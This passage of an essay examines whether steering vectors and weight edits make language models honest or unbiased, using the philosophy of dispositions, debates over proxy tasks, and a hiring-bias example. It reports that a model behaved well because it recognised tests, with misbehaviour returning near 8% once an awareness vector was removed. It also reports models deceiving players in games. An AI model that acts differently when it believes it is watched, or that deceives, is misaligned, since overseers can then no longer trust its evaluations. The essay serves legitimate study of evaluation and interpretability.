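If the directions do badly on these checks, the researcher should conclude that this model has no clean direction for respect. Even if they do well, Sood describes the result only as the effect of moving along a direction in one model, not as the effect of respect in general. The same limit would be appropriate for claims about honesty.

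Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers overstate their results. They had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and about half of the claims (53.5%) could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. This is a rough figure. The coding treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim and ignored hedging, and the figure falls to 47% if some conventional phrases are not counted as overstatement. When seven language models repeated the exercise, their ratings of the size of these gaps matched only moderately.

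### Does an edit that works need any of this?

A developer might reply that if an edit stops a model from deceiving people, it doesn't matter whether the edit acts on "honesty". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a good case for this attitude. It recommends judging methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a larger goal.

Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, but this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers didn't need a detailed account of how the model recognised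 tests.

The team at Google DeepMind also has reasons to distrust more theoretical measures of progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and learned little about whether they were useful from reducing their approximation error. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

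Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. They support this with similar evidence about classifiers, which in their view failed on unfamiliar data because the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over.

The audit partly supports each side. Someone who uses the vector to find examples of bad behaviour can read the transcripts and doesn't need to know exactly what the vector represents. But someone who reports that the model misbehaves 8% of the time *when it doesn't suspect a test* is making a causal claim, and the vector itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers call ruling out such side effects a "core difficulty". They also warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark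 by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" but still miss strategic deception.

Under the pragmatic view, researchers don't need to explain everything about a model, but they still need to rule out alternative explanations when they claim more than they tested. The weakness of the opposing view is that Joshi and colleagues haven't yet shown that their approach predicts failures in advance. They say it could help researchers rule out some failures before deployment, but acknowledge that they have yet to test its predictions.

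### Situations that never arise

Calling a model honest goes beyond what any test can show, because it implies something about conversations that nobody will ever have with the model. Philosophers call such properties *dispositions*. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility concerns what the glass would do if struck. Belief seems to be similar. According to Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), having a belief involves being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. If that is right, a test of whether a model says what it believes has to sample two dispositions, the model's honesty and its belief.

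One account of dispositions, which David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed, is that a glass is fragile if it would break in a large enough proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. This suits honesty, which comes in degrees. Suppose that an edited model is honest in every game of Four Bridges and in half of all other situations. If such games make up 10% of the situations that matter, the model is honest in only

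0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

of them. The difficulty is deciding how much each situation should count. A single lie about a gas leak might matter more than a thousand honest answers about geography.

Averages can mislead about honesty, as they can about hiring. In an experiment in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), GPT-4 became much less consistently truthful when ten earlier answers in its context were untruthful, although its average truthfulness didn't change drastically. Situations in which honesty puts the speaker at a disadvantage deserve particular attention. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) notes that psychologists treat honesty as both a behaviour and a trait, and cites a definition that includes not deceiving others even when this is to one's own disadvantage.

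### Masks, mimics and finks

It would be simplest to say that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of case that cause trouble for this idea:

- A *mask* blocks the effect of a disposition. Packing material stops a glass from breaking, but the glass still seems fragile.
- A *mimic* produces the effect without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hates the sound it makes when struck might tear it apart.
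- A *fink* changes the disposition itself at the critical moment. A device attached to a dead electrical wire senses that a conductor is about to touch it, and makes the wire live.

An honesty edit could resemble any of these. It masks the model's dishonesty if the model is still disposed to deceive and the edit only blocks the result. It mimics honesty if it produces true statements in a way unrelated to what the model believes. It acts as a fink if it temporarily changes whatever the model's honesty consists in. Herbster and colleagues' gated edits look most like finks, because they act only on tokens that seem dishonest, but it is still an open question whether they change the model's honesty or only its output.

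An experiment could help to identify mimics. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that a thing counts as fragile only if it breaks through a direct and standard process, which excludes the dish. For honesty, the standard process presumably leads from what the speaker believes to what it says. If an edit makes the model selling a car with worn brakes admit the wear, researchers could then give the model a convincing but false mechanic's report that the brakes are fine, and check that its belief has changed. An honest model would then tell the buyer that the brakes are fine. If the edited model kept saying that they were worn, the edit would be producing a particular answer rather than a sincere one.

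### Is the model honest, or only the model with its vector?

Even if a steered model passes every test of this kind, the model itself arguably hasn't become honest. Lewis held that two things with exactly the same internal properties have the same dispositions, as long as the same laws of nature apply to them. The steered Qwen model has the same weights as the unsteered one, which deceived other players in most games. On this view, steering doesn't make the weights more honest, just as packing a glass doesn't make it tougher. This matters when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can run them without the steering vector.

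The case for calling the steered model honest starts from a different view of the packed glass. The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without its packing*. Similarly, the steered model wouldn't be disposed to deceive, only to deceive without its vector. Some dispositions also seem to depend on a thing's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a key that can no longer open a front door because somebody has changed the lock, though the key itself hasn't changed. If honesty can depend on surroundings too, the vector could be part of what makes a model honest.

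The line between a model and its edit is also partly a matter of bookkeeping. In many networks, the last step of an MLP multiplies its internal activations a by a table of weights W and adds a fixed vector b:

MLP output = Wa + b

Adding a steering vector v to every token at that layer gives Wa + b + v. A developer could delete the steering code, replace b with b + v in the model's file, and get the same outputs on every text. (If a model has no b, the developer could add one.) The gentler gated edit from Herbster and colleagues is nearly as easy to build in. When a token's projection p is below the boundary m, the edit adds

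2α × (m − p) × u

where u is the honesty direction and α is the strength. One extra unit that computes m − p when this is positive, and 0 otherwise, would do the same.

Some accounts of dispositions seem to imply that a model could become honest because somebody moved a few numbers from one file to another, which would be strange. Choi argues that a thing isn't fragile if its own structure would make it lose its brittleness when struck, even if it is otherwise just like a fragile glass. Other philosophers disagree. If Choi is right and steering resembles such a case, moving the steering vector from a separate file into the weights could end the model's disposition to deceive without changing any of its outputs.

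It therefore seems best to specify whether a claim is about the whole system or only the weights. For someone who uses a chatbot that always runs with the steering vector, the whole system matters, and it is reasonable to call that system honest if it passes enough varied tests. For someone who downloads the weights, or an attacker who can switch the vector off, what matters is the weights, which steering hasn't changed.

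Honesty produced by training can be only slightly more genuine than honesty produced by a steering vector, even though training changes the weights. The honesty-trained model in Four Bridges was trained through an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that a developer can remove about as easily as a vector. Further training can also undo honesty stored in the weights themselves, as the training on risky financial data did. Evidence that training works in more situations would be a better reason to prefer it. Training could have this advantage because it can adjust many parts of the network to many examples, while a steering vector pushes in one direction.

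Editing the weights doesn't always work better than steering. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares steering with deleting selected weights in Qwen2.5-32B. The better method depended on the test and on how much damage to ordinary text, measured by the rise in perplexity, was acceptable. On LIARS' BENCH, when perplexity could rise by at most 5%, deleting weights made the model honest 90.6% of the time, compared with 47.4% for steering. On AI Liar, steering led by 58.0% to 46.6% when the limit was about 8%, but deleting weights reached 83.0% when the limit was 14%. Steering at its strongest scored 93% and 97% on the two tests but raised perplexity by 62%.

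### Three meanings of "unbiased"

People can agree about everything an edit did to a model and still disagree about whether the model is now unbiased, because they may use "unbiased" to mean different things. It might mean that the model ignores gender, that it treats men and women alike when their cases match, or that it selects the same share of each for interview.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Among the qualified applicants, 6 men and 12 women have had a career break. An edited model might follow any of these rules:

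| Rule | Does changing only the name change the decision? | Qualified men and women invited | All men and women invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite qualified applicants who haven't had a career break | Never | 90% and 70% | 54% and 28% |
| Invite all qualified applicants | Never | 100% and 100% | 60% and 40% |
| Invite 50 qualified men, all 40 qualified women and 10 other women | Sometimes | 83% and 100% | 50% and 50% |

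The rule about career breaks ignores gender, and a model that followed it would show no gap in Karvonen and Marks's main experiment, which varied only names and pronouns. But qualified women do worse than qualified men under this rule. Whether that is unequal treatment depends on which cases count as matched. The rule treats matched cases alike if an applicant with a career break matches only others with a break, but not if qualifications are all that should matter. A defender of the constitutive view might add that career breaks are part of gender, so the model isn't ignoring gender.

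Inviting equal shares of men and women conflicts with treating equally qualified people alike, and no edit can avoid this conflict while the groups differ in qualifications. Suppose that a model invites a share q of qualified applicants and a share u of unqualified ones, regardless of gender. The gap between men and women is then

(0.6q + 0.4u) − (0.4q + 0.6u) = 0.2 × (q − u)

This is zero only if q = u, which means that qualifications make no difference to the model's decisions.

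A model can also treat matched cases alike without ignoring gender. Suppose an early layer scores Mark's résumé at 60 and Maria's otherwise identical résumé at 55, and a later layer adds 5 points for women. Both end up with 60. If an edit removes gender between the two layers but leaves the scores alone, Maria stays at 55. A probe would detect less information about gender after the edit, but the two final scores, which were equal before, would differ by 5 points.
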